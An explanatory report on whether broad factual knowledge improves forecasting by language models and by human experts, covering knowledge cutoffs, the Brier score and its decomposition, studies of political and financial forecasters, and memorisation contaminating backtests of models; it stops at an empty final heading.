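# Does broad factual knowledge make language models better forecasters?

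## How could knowing more facts improve a forecast?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on a very large body of writing adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are good. The model also picks up more facts than any person could remember, such as election results, drug side effects and the plots of obscure films. A forecast is a probability for an event whose outcome nobody knows yet, such as a 30% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting.

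A fact can improve a language model's forecast in several ways, but a model can also store a fact in its parameters without it helping at all. Two nearly opposite views are therefore plausible at first sight. By 2026 the best forecasting systems built on language models had come close to superforecasters, people with top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, which could suggest that the models forecast well because they know so much. Some writers in the financial press have concluded instead that know-it-all models forecast poorly.

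### Stored knowledge, retrieval and reasoning

A model can get facts for a forecast from stored knowledge, retrieval, or both. Stored knowledge is the facts it can produce from its trained parameters, without looking anything up. Retrieval means fetching outside information, such as news or data, and giving it to the model before it answers. The model then reasons about these facts, usually by writing out intermediate steps before answering.

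In practice, stored knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored in a model's parameters if the model could supply it after seeing the passage that leads up to it. Then they asked ordinary questions about the same fact, in different wordings and in both directions (where did the band Oasis play its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% of them. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not state directly. Developers very probably train on Wikipedia, so models are unlikely to have stored more obscure material as completely.

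Reasoning can help a language model recall facts, and some of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated over and over, and accuracy on one set of factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Real reasoning did better than the filler, largely because the model mentioned related facts before answering. A high score on a factual quiz can therefore reflect a large store of facts, a good way of retrieving them, or both.

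A model's stored knowledge also stops at its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the specification page for a model released on September 1, 2026, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of June 2026, which the company defines as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same month for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, so in December 2026 that model's stored knowledge is about half a year old.

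A single date describes a model's knowledge cutoff only roughly. Cheng, Marone and Weller (2024) found in *Dated Data* that the effective cutoff often lies far from the one the developer reports and differs between sources of training text, partly because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old material. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that models frequently have several partial cutoffs from successive phases of training. A model's knowledge of one country's politics may be months more out of date than its knowledge of another's, and users have no easy way to tell.

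### What facts can contribute

Take the question whether a drug that has just entered its final round of trials will win approval within three years.

Most basically, factual knowledge can supply a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a new drug has a reasonable starting point if they know how often drugs at its stage win approval. Broad knowledge adds more past cases and more ways to group them, such as all drugs, all cancer drugs, or all drugs from small companies. These groups may have quite different approval rates, and choosing among them takes judgment.

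Facts also help a forecaster understand causes. Someone who knows how the compound acts on the body, and why regulators rejected two chemically similar compounds, has a reason to move away from the base rate and some idea of how far. Facts about the present situation, such as whether the company is running out of money or the trial has stopped recruiting patients, can outweigh everything in the historical record. They are also the most likely to fall after the model's knowledge cutoff, which is why retrieval matters so much for current questions.

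*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested how current facts affect forecasts. Its test, Prophet Arena, uses questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. On a sample of 100 events, models forecast best on average when given both news and prices, and worst when given neither. They did nearly as well with prices alone as with both, presumably because traders had already taken the news into account. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model was right 86–94% of the time when the retrieved news mentioned the correct answer, but only about 26–33% when it did not.

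The evidence that causal knowledge helps is weaker. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances from 2024 to early 2026 into forecasting questions. On advances after its cutoff, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the technical route behind the advance from four options 79% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When asked whether a described advance would happen by a stated date, it was right 49% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. None of the six models in the study got above 53%. The questions may be part of the difficulty, since the researchers made the false versions by altering real findings, and an altered finding can look about as plausible as the original. Still, the models clearly knew a lot about how such advances work, and that knowledge barely helped them predict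 whether one would happen in time.

### From a fact to a probability

A forecaster who knows a useful fact must still recall it, see that it is relevant to the question, weigh it against the other evidence and turn the result into a probability. Research on language models has found examples of failure at each of these steps.

Models often recall facts only approximately. Yang and colleagues asked models about Kalshi events from before their cutoffs, including which song topped an American music chart on July 13, 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right song but took its answer from the chart dated July 15. The wrong date didn't affect this answer, but it would matter on a question that depended on the exact date. Worse, two of the models reported recognising events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about weather and politics was false. Such false memories may do more harm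 than gaps in memory. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, found that forecasts were worse when models recalled similar past events wrongly than when they failed to recall them. Gekhman and colleagues also found that a model that invents a fact while reasoning is more likely to reach a wrong answer.

Knowing a fact doesn't guarantee that a model will recognize when it is relevant. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled to answer questions that reversed the order in which the source text had presented a fact, but had no such trouble when they could pick the answer from a list. The models had stored the fact but failed to recall it when the question was worded differently. Forecasting questions seldom resemble the passages from which a model learned the useful facts. A question about a drug's approval may not mention liver damage, even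 if liver damage caused the last three compounds of its type to fail.

Strong and weaker models seem to differ more in how well they weigh evidence than in how well they find it. Yang and colleagues had a language model grade the written reasoning behind forecasts on a five-point scale, and human graders who checked a sample gave similar marks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 3.66 for extracting evidence, but GPT-5 scored 4.14 for combining it into a judgment, while Gemini scored 3.19.

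Forecasts of armed conflict provide an extreme case of poor weighing. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whether conflict deaths in each of 22 countries would rise more than 30% above their recent level over the next month. The prompts gave only the country's name and the dates. Llama answered yes in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage per violent event. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and so missed five escalations. In effect, the models based these forecasts only on whether they classed a country as violent or calm.

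Nemkova compared Llama and GPT-4o with a simple statistical formula that used eleven figures on recent violence and no country names. The formula scored 0.40, Llama 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of escalations caught with the share of alarms that proved right. The comparison favored the formula, because the models had no recent data. But when Nemkova added recent counts of violent events to the models' instructions, their scores fell to 0.25 for Llama and 0.17 for GPT-4o. The formula still had an advantage, because the counts left out the death tolls it used. The most natural explanation for why relevant evidence made the forecasts worse is that the models could not combine it with what they had already learned about each country.

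Wu and colleagues tried to find out whether models' forecasts about science suffer more from missing information or from poor use of it. Letting models search for material from before their cutoffs improved their answers, but unrestricted search often improved them by more. On questions about dates, GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.07 with the restricted search and by another 0.44 with the unrestricted one. Unrestricted search can find the published result itself, however, so much of the second gain may reflect how unpredictable science is. A more direct comparison gave people the same evidence as GPT-4o on 100 questions about AI research. The people got 73% of the yes/no questions right, and the model got 52.5%. They answered after the events had happened, and although they were told to skip anything they recognised, they may have half-remembered some answers. Still, the result suggests that the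 evidence supported better forecasts than GPT-4o made from it.

### Scoring the number

The last step is to put a number on a judgment. Counting right and wrong answers is not enough to measure how good that number is. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. Both expect the event, so they are right equally often, but only Alice has the correct probability.

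The usual remedy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each question, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coding the outcome 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all questions. Lower is better: perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. In the example Alice can expect 0.24 and Bob 0.40. (Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for every possible answer, as Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, does, and for yes/no questions it comes out twice as large.)

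The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when forecasters state the probability they believe. A little algebra shows why. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot control the first term on the right. The second is zero when q equals p and grows with any exaggeration or hedging. The score would lose this property if it averaged absolute differences instead of squared ones. Alice could then expect 0.48 for her honest 60% and Bob 0.40 for his false certainty, so Bob would get the better (lower) score.

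A low Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination, also called resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all.

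In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into these parts plus a third that depends only on the events. In words:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

To write it as a formula, let b be the base rate, f a stated probability, and r the frequency with which events happened when the forecaster stated f. Then, in the form that *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) also uses,

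Brier score = b(1 − b) − average of (r − b)² + average of (f − r)²

Uncertainty, b(1 − b), is the score for always stating the base rate. The score falls with discrimination, which is how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and rises with miscalibration, which is how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Other strictly proper scores, for which the honest probability is the only best answer, split in the same way. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the result to questions with more than two possible answers.

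The split shows how much a fact can improve a forecast. Suppose events of some kind happen 30% of the time. One forecaster knows only that, states 30% every time and scores 0.21. A second forecaster knows enough to sort the events into two groups. Two thirds of the events are in a group where 20% happen, and the rest are in a group where 50% happen. Stating 20% for the first group and 50% for the second improves the score to 0.19. But if the second forecaster is overconfident and states 0% and 100% instead, the score is 0.30. That is worse than the first forecaster's score, and worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time.

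| Forecast | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 20% or 50% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 10% or 60% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0% or 100% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The last three rows all reflect real extra knowledge, with the same discrimination of 0.02. Mild overconfidence, in the third row, cancels half the gain from that knowledge. Rounding to certainty adds a penalty more than five times as large as the gain. The gain is fully cancelled when the stated probabilities miss by about 14 percentage points in each group. In general, a forecast beats the base rate only if its discrimination is larger than its miscalibration (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, 2013).

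Overconfidence is easier for someone else to correct than missing information. Anyone with the overconfident forecaster's record could read each "0%" as 20% and each "100%" as 50%, which would bring the Brier score back to 0.19. Relabelling can't help the forecaster who always says 30%, because those forecasts don't distinguish between the two groups. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of a good forecaster, and careless recalibration can even destroy information. Resin found that, on one standard set of images, a recalibration method for image classifiers cut miscalibration to a seventh of its former level, but the Brier score more than doubled and the share of wrong labels rose from about 5% to 11%.

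Language models can be overconfident or underconfident. On the yes/no questions in the study by Wu and colleagues, all six models were overconfident, with average gaps of 16 to 31 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. GPT-5.4's gap was about 3 points when choosing among technical routes, so the same model can be well calibrated on one kind of question and poorly calibrated on another. Yang and colleagues found underconfidence in Llama 4 Scout, which rarely gave probabilities close to 100%, even when market prices were that high and the event later happened.

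### Two positions

On one view, a model forecasts better the more facts it has learned. Yang and colleagues express the hope behind this view when they suggest that the ability to predict the next word may lead to the ability to predict the next event. Each new fact would be a possible base rate, cause or clue, so a model with more of them should discriminate better across a wide range of questions. The other view is that knowledge and forecasting skill are largely separate. Its supporters can cite Wu and colleagues' results and an ablation study described in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

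Comparing how many facts different models recall with how well they forecast would not show whether knowledge improves forecasts, because larger models tend to both know more and reason better. Either advantage could produce the better forecasts. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the amount a model memorises grows roughly with the logarithm of its size, so each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same amount. A better test would use a single model and compare subjects it remembers well with subjects it remembers badly, or change only the facts available to it. It would also report discrimination and calibration separately, because on the Brier score alone, the extra facts appear not to have helped the forecaster at 0.30 in the worked example.

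## Do people who know more forecast better, in finance and elsewhere?

Knowledge and reasoning are easier to measure separately in people than in language models. A psychologist can give volunteers a current-affairs quiz and an abstract reasoning test, then score their forecasts for a year or two and see which test score correlates with accuracy. Researchers have also scored forecasts by people whose jobs require deep knowledge of one subject, such as political scientists, currency dealers and stock analysts.

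### Political experts and informed outsiders

The best-known study is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war between countries. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes (a government might lose ground at the next election, keep its position or strengthen it), and the expert divided ten points among them. The project ran for almost 20 years, long enough to see how the forecasts turned out, and Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination separately.

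Tetlock compared specialists with "dilettantes", professionals who were forecasting outside their own field. On average the two groups did about equally well, according to a summary of the book by the investment research site CXO Advisory, though the specialists beat undergraduates. Knowledge seems to have helped up to about the level of a well-informed professional and added little beyond that. Forecasters in general gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and specialists made this error more than dilettantes did. A plausible reason is that someone who knows a country well can think of more ways for its government to fall.

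These questions were hard. Some, posed in 1988, were about the next five years, such as whether apartheid in South Africa would end without violence. Mellers, Stone and colleagues note in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) that the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models.

A recent tournament with a shorter horizon gave a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, and others were experts on these subjects. The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The experts' knowledge may have made up for their having less practice at forecasting.

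### Knowledge beside other traits

Job titles are a crude measure of knowledge. Mellers and colleagues measured knowledge directly in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, analyzed 743 volunteers who took part in both of the first two seasons and made at least 30 forecasts. The volunteers could choose among 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date, and attempted 121 on average.

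The volunteers took two true/false tests of current affairs, with 35 statements in the first year and 50 in the second. One statement was "Azerbaijan and Armenia have formally settled their border dispute." The researchers also measured the volunteers' intelligence with abstract pattern puzzles and trick questions, and their open-mindedness with a questionnaire. The table gives the correlation of each trait or condition with the Brier score. A lower score is better, so a negative correlation means that people with more of the trait tended to forecast better.

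| What the researchers recorded | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| How often the person updated a forecast | −.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | −.30 |
| Working in a team | −.30 |
| Intelligence | −.22 |
| Political knowledge | −.22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | −.17 |
| Open-mindedness | −.10 |

Political knowledge predicted accuracy about as well as intelligence did, and neither predicted it very well. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in accuracy that go with a trait. That share is about 5% for knowledge, 5% for intelligence, 1% for open-mindedness and 24% for updating. (One sentence in the article puts the correlation between knowledge and accuracy at .59, but the article's own table shows that this is the correlation between the two knowledge tests.)

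Knowledge still predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for intelligence, open-mindedness, training and teamwork, and people who did well on the knowledge tests did hardly better than others on the pattern puzzles, so knowledge was not just a stand-in for intelligence. The true link is probably a little stronger than the table shows. The knowledge tests were noisy, and the standard correction for noise would strengthen each test's correlation with accuracy from about −.2 to about −.27. Also, every volunteer had a degree and most knew a lot about politics, so the study compared well-informed people with slightly better-informed ones.

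Mellers and colleagues give an example of how such knowledge could help. Forecasters had to predict whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Someone who had read only that most members favored recognition might think it was imminent, but a forecaster who knew how the UN worked would also realize that the Security Council's permanent members could stall the vote in several ways.

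Knowledgeable people also updated their forecasts more often, and the researchers estimated that this accounts for somewhat under half of the link between knowledge and accuracy. It is unclear whether knowledge caused the updating, since people who enjoyed the tournament may have both updated more and learned more about politics. Updating brings in newer information, much as retrieval does for a language model. When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast on a question, frequent updaters no longer had an advantage, but political knowledge was still linked to accuracy.

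The evidence of causation is strongest for teamwork and training, because the researchers randomly assigned people to them. The training taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and guard against wishful thinking. It included no instruction in politics, yet it correlated with accuracy only a little less strongly than political knowledge did.

A later paper, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2025) by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy. The test includes some real forecasting questions, which help predict performance on other forecasting questions. In an earlier version of the paper, the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40%. One task checks whether people wrongly treat 9 in 100 as a larger chance than 1 in 10, and another checks how well they revise a probability when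 given new information. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at such revisions predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. An intelligent person may therefore still lack skills specific to forecasting, although these results don't show how much subject knowledge would add to those skills.

### When extra knowledge makes forecasts worse

In finance, people with more training have sometimes made worse forecasts. Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991), in *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*, describe an experiment that Staël von Holstein published in 1972. Over 20 weeks, 72 people forecast how much the prices of 12 stocks would change in the next two weeks by assigning a probability to each of five ranges. Only three people did better than they would have by giving every range 20% every time. Statisticians did best, followed by stock market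 experts, business students, business teachers and bankers.

Yates and colleagues then tested 14 undergraduates and 17 graduate students from finance classes at the University of Michigan. The typical graduate student had taken five finance courses, and the typical undergraduate three. Some 59% of the graduate students had done work related to finance, compared with 21% of the undergraduates. Early in 1986, the students forecast changes in the share prices and earnings of 31 companies for the first quarter. For each company, they spread their probabilities over six ranges, from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%. They could take the material home and consult any source except one another.

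The researchers used the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The median undergraduate scored 1.15 on share prices and 1.10 on earnings, while the median graduate student scored 1.20 and 1.25. The undergraduates did better, but both groups' medians were worse than the 0.83 they would have scored on either task by giving all six ranges the same probability.

Neither group showed any ability to tell which companies would do better, and the groups' average forecasts were about equally far from what happened. The graduate students were less accurate overall because their probabilities varied more from company to company, in ways unrelated to the outcomes.

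The Brier score penalizes such variation, as another way of splitting it shows. With b again as the base rate and f as the stated probability, the score for a yes/no event is

Brier score = b(1 − b) + (average of f − b)² + variance of f − 2 × covariance of f with the outcome

The covariance is positive when a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen. If it is zero, any variation in the forecasts makes the score worse. Suppose an event happens 30% of the time. A forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21. One who relies on meaningless signs, saying 10% half the time and 50% the other half, scores 0.25, even though the average forecast is still 30%. If the average stays right, varying the forecasts improves the score only when the covariance is more than half the forecasts' variance.

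Yates and colleagues think the graduate students most likely relied on signs that their courses and work had taught them to look for but that did not predict anything. The researchers could not rule out that the signs were good and the students misused them. Either way, the undergraduates had fewer theories about what moves a company's shares and stayed closer to equal odds.

This small study of students covered a single unusual quarter. About 61% of the companies' shares rose by more than 10%, but such rises had occurred only about 28% of the time in the two years of price data the students received. That surprise explains some of the poor scores, but a student who had copied the past frequencies would still have scored 0.73 on prices.

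Working professionals have done badly too. In Törngren and Montgomery's *Worse Than Chance?* (2004), stock market professionals did worse than both laypeople and chance. Hemlin (2016) found the same for forecasts of three-month returns on Swedish stock indices and sectors. Professionals and others were equally accurate at forecasting risk (how much prices would swing), and both groups beat chance.

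### Why public knowledge does little to predict prices

The usual explanation for poor price forecasts is that market prices already reflect what the public knows. If a company announces good results from a drug trial, traders who see that its shares are underpriced buy them, which raises the price until the shares are no longer a bargain. After that, knowing about the trial doesn't help anyone predict the price, because only news that traders did not expect will move it. *Financial Forecasting in the Lab and the Field* (Bao, Corgnet and colleagues, 2022) reports that many finance scholars conclude that success at predicting share prices can only be luck.

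The argument has limits, because a trader with inside information can still forecast well, and Bao and colleagues cite research showing that psychological biases can leave prices wrong. Someone also has to make the trades that correct a price. LeCompte's *Finding the Sources and Methods of Financial Expertise in a Haystack* summarizes a 2005 review by Ericsson, Andersson and Cokely, *The Enigma of Financial Expertise*, which found that expert investors beat stock indexes by a small margin before trading costs, but not by enough to cover those costs. The review adds that the experts' own trading is what makes markets efficient. Knowledge can therefore matter a great deal to the market as a whole while giving any one trader very little advantage over the others. Even professionals investing their own money may gain little from their knowledge. ScienceNordic's *Average Swedes can do as well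 as financial experts* reports that researchers used tax records to examine the private investments of 84 Swedish fund managers and found that they did no better than ordinary investors.

The same argument may explain why Hemlin's participants could predict risk but not returns. If everyone expects a share to rise next month, buyers push its price up today and the expected rise disappears. Expecting wide swings doesn't remove them in the same way, so someone who knows which industries are volatile can keep predicting their risk correctly.

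Company earnings are also different from share prices, because traders do not set them. Yates and colleagues argue that earnings depend more directly on a company's own characteristics and actions, while its share price also moves with rumors and with traders' beliefs about one another. Someone who knows a company's customers, costs and contracts can partly work out what it will earn. After the researchers removed the effect of the base rates, both groups of students had done better on earnings than on prices. Earnings are still hard to predict, however. For the same 31 companies, the average forecast of leading professional analysts had a correlation of only .22 with actual earnings.

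### Where specialists do better

Studies of stock analysts, who forecast company earnings, find benefits from specialization. Clement (1999) linked accuracy to experience and to covering fewer industries, and Bradley, Gokkaya and Liu (2017) linked it to having previously worked in the industry. In their review, Ericsson and colleagues similarly report that the best investing results came from people who waited for opportunities among a few companies they knew in depth.

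Experience may explain less of analysts' accuracy than it appears to. Jacob, Lys and Neale (1999), in *Expertise in Forecasting Performance of Security Analysts*, found that experienced analysts were more accurate only when the comparison ignored how good each analyst was at forecasting the particular company. Perhaps analysts who forecast a company well keep covering it, so their accuracy leads to more experience. Accuracy also depended on the brokerage house, so some of what looks like an analyst's knowledge may be the employer's.

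Professionals forecast exchange rates slightly more accurately than amateurs in *Professional vs. amateur judgment accuracy* (Önkal, Yates and colleagues, 2003). The study compared 40 professionals, who forecast exchange rates for their companies, with 57 business students in Ankara. The Turkish economy was volatile at the time, and the students were used to trading foreign currency in daily life. Each participant forecast ten exchange rates on five consecutive days and again in five consecutive weeks. One day ahead, the median professional's typical error was 0.30% and the median student's was 0.40%. One week ahead, the errors were 0.90% and 1.00%.

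These differences were too consistent to be chance, but the differences between individuals were much larger. In the weekly forecasts, the best professional had a typical error of 0.30% and the worst 1.90%, while the students ranged from 0.50% to 1.60%. The professionals seem to have done well by relying heavily on information that was predictive, which Yates and colleagues' graduate students had failed to do with stocks. The result may not hold for other currencies or periods. In *A systematic comparison of professional exchange rate forecasts with the judgemental forecasts* (2006), novices who saw only past euro–dollar rates forecast that rate more accurately than professionals.

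Bao and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of knowledge and reasoning ability in finance. They recruited certified Japanese analysts, with more than ten years' experience on average, and students from an elite university who probably matched the analysts in reasoning ability but knew less about finance. To help tell the two effects apart, they also recruited students from a less selective university, who were probably weaker in both. All participants could earn money for accuracy.

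In three of the four tasks, participants saw only unlabeled charts, either of random series or of unnamed American stocks, so knowledge of companies and the economy could not help. Across these tasks, the analysts did no better than the elite students. The fourth task was to forecast the Nikkei, Japan's main share index, three to four weeks ahead, which 74% of the analysts had done at least once in the previous year. The analysts did better than the students on this task. Differences in financial literacy largely explained the gap, and reasoning ability did not contribute substantially.

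This is good evidence that knowledge helps when a task gives people a chance to use it. It is also surprising, since the efficient-market argument implies that nobody should be able to predict a share index. But the analysts had paid services that supplied live market updates and technical indicators, so some of their advantage may have come from looking things up rather than from what they already knew.

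### Feedback and practice

People also differ in how much opportunity they have to learn which of their beliefs are useful. Mellers and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued that people develop skill only if their environment is stable enough to learn from and they have opportunities to practice. Weather forecasters, who are very accurate, make many judgments and soon find out whether each was right. Currency dealers also get immediate feedback, but Önkal and colleagues doubt that most of them study it as carefully as weather forecasters do.

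Political experts usually get much less feedback. A specialist who predicts in 1988 what will happen by 1993 may wait five years for the result, and can then easily explain away a miss. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers answered questions that stayed open for 109 days on average, and received a new score whenever one closed. Practice may have reduced the advantage of intelligence. The correlation between pattern-puzzle scores and the Brier score was −.22 on the first 50 questions and −.10 on the last 50.

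Feedback does not help much if there is little to learn. Staël von Holstein gave participants their scores every two weeks, and they hardly improved over 20 weeks. Yates and colleagues suggest that mistaken beliefs last so long in business and medicine because so many causes affect each outcome that nobody can tell from unaided observation which signs were worthless. People also keep adding new signs to the ones they already use.

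### Accuracy and confidence

Results on accuracy vary with the task, but most of the evidence on confidence shows that experts are too sure of themselves. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said the book's major finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident". LeCompte's *Expert Overconfidence?* summarizes a study in which 33 traders and 90 investment bankers were more overconfident than advanced finance students. Among other things, the professionals predicted ranges that were too narrow.

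A survey of American finance chiefs by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) shows that forecasters can be overconfident even when their forecasts are unbiased on average. According to Bao and colleagues, the survey went to 2,000 to 3,000 financial officers each quarter for ten years, and 5–8% of them replied. Their predictions for the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were on average neither too high nor too low. But the ranges they gave around those predictions were too narrow to reflect how far actual returns could differ from them, and this did not improve over the years of the survey.

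In the Turkish study, both professionals and students expected about 20% of their forecasts to match the exchange rate exactly, but only 6% of the daily forecasts and 2% of the weekly ones did. The professionals were more accurate than the students but overestimated their accuracy just as much. Önkal and colleagues found that apparent overconfidence could turn into underconfidence when people expressed their confidence in a different form or at a different point in the task.

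Confidence is a poor guide to which expert to believe. In Hemlin's study, professionals' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and more confident laypeople were less accurate. In Tetlock's study, the more overconfident forecasters tended to be more prominent in the media.

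## How can remembered answers be told apart from foresight?

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers made their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, but a language model given the same questions today has probably been trained on the answers. Researchers often test models on past events anyway, a method called backtesting, because they can score the forecasts immediately instead of waiting months or years. This risks look-ahead contamination, in which a model appears to have foresight because it has already encountered the outcome in training or through search. A model with more information about past events can therefore appear better at predicting them.

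### Skill and memory can give the same answer

Suppose a researcher asks a model whose training data includes 2019 to forecast that year's inflation from what people knew in 2018. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that the answer, right or wrong, can't show the researcher anything about forecasting skill. The researcher needs the answer of a model trained in the same way but only on text from before 2019, and that model doesn't exist. The real model may have worked out a correct figure from the 2018 evidence or simply remembered it. If the figure is wrong, the model may have made a real forecasting error or imitated the forecasts people published in 2018, which were also wrong.

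The missing model could have given any answer, whatever the real model outputs, so economists would say its answer is not identified. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that giving the model extra instructions cannot change this. Further training to make the model forget later events doesn't solve the problem either, because an outside observer cannot tell whether the model has forgotten a fact or learned to withhold it.

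Later knowledge can also affect tasks that do not look like forecasts, such as rating the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on earlier text might rate the article as optimistic, while one trained on text about the 2008 crash might rate it as negative, even though the article doesn't mention the crash. Copying out the names and dates in the article is safer, because later events don't change the right answer.

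The proof establishes what follows without further assumptions, not that models recall every past outcome. If a model remembered almost nothing about a series, it would be reasonable to credit its good forecasts to something other than memory, so the practical question is how much models remember.

### What models remember about the economy

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, by asking it for the exact value of a named statistic on a given date. They also showed it a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked when they appeared.

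| Task for GPT-4o | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate (average error) | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation (average error) | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth (average error) | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 daily close (average error) | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Month and year of headlines (share correct) | 90% | 21% |

The samples after the cutoff are small, with only six quarters for GDP, but the drop is too large and too consistent to be an accident. A model can also make small errors without remembering the answers. When the prompt included the S&P 500's two previous closing values, GPT-4o's average error on the index was low both before the cutoff (0.5%) and after it (0.6%), because the index seldom moves far in a day. The direction of the move is better evidence of memory, since GPT-4o got it right 81% of the time before the cutoff and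 54% after.

GPT-4o recalled share prices most accurately for large companies. For month-end prices from 2014 to 2023, its average error was about 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth.

*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on quarterly statistics going back to the 1940s. The model recalled unemployment and consumer price inflation well, with typical errors in the 2010s of 0.07 and 0.15 percentage points. It did much worse on growth in GDP (1.07 points) and industrial production (2.60 points). Both series vary a lot from quarter to quarter, and the model reproduced the booms and recessions but missed many of the smaller swings. GPT-4o's recall of GDP looks far better in the table above, and Crane and colleagues suggest that differences between models or prompts explain such gaps.

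The researchers also found that the model's estimates included information from after the date in question. Statistical agencies publish an early estimate of GDP and then revise it, sometimes for years. When they asked the model for the first published figure, its answers were best described as a blend of about two thirds first estimate and one third revised figure, which a forecaster working at the time could not have known.

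The researchers also tested whether information from the following quarter leaked into the model's estimates. They told the model to ignore all later data, then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, the gap between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. A simple comparison showed no link, but after the researchers controlled for current, recent and expected growth, the model's estimates leaned toward the coming surprise. They call this evidence preliminary.

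The model also made mistakes about when figures came out. For each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, the researchers asked it which month's figures were the latest available for each of 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of days, for at least one indicator, most of the answers named a month whose figures had not yet been published. It was even more common for the model to name an older month after newer figures had come out.

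When Crane and colleagues asked the model to pose as a forecaster at past dates, it was about as accurate as professional forecasters, and often slightly more so. They suggest that leaked information improved the forecasts while imprecise memory made them worse, so a contaminated backtest can still produce believable scores.

### Instructions and disguises

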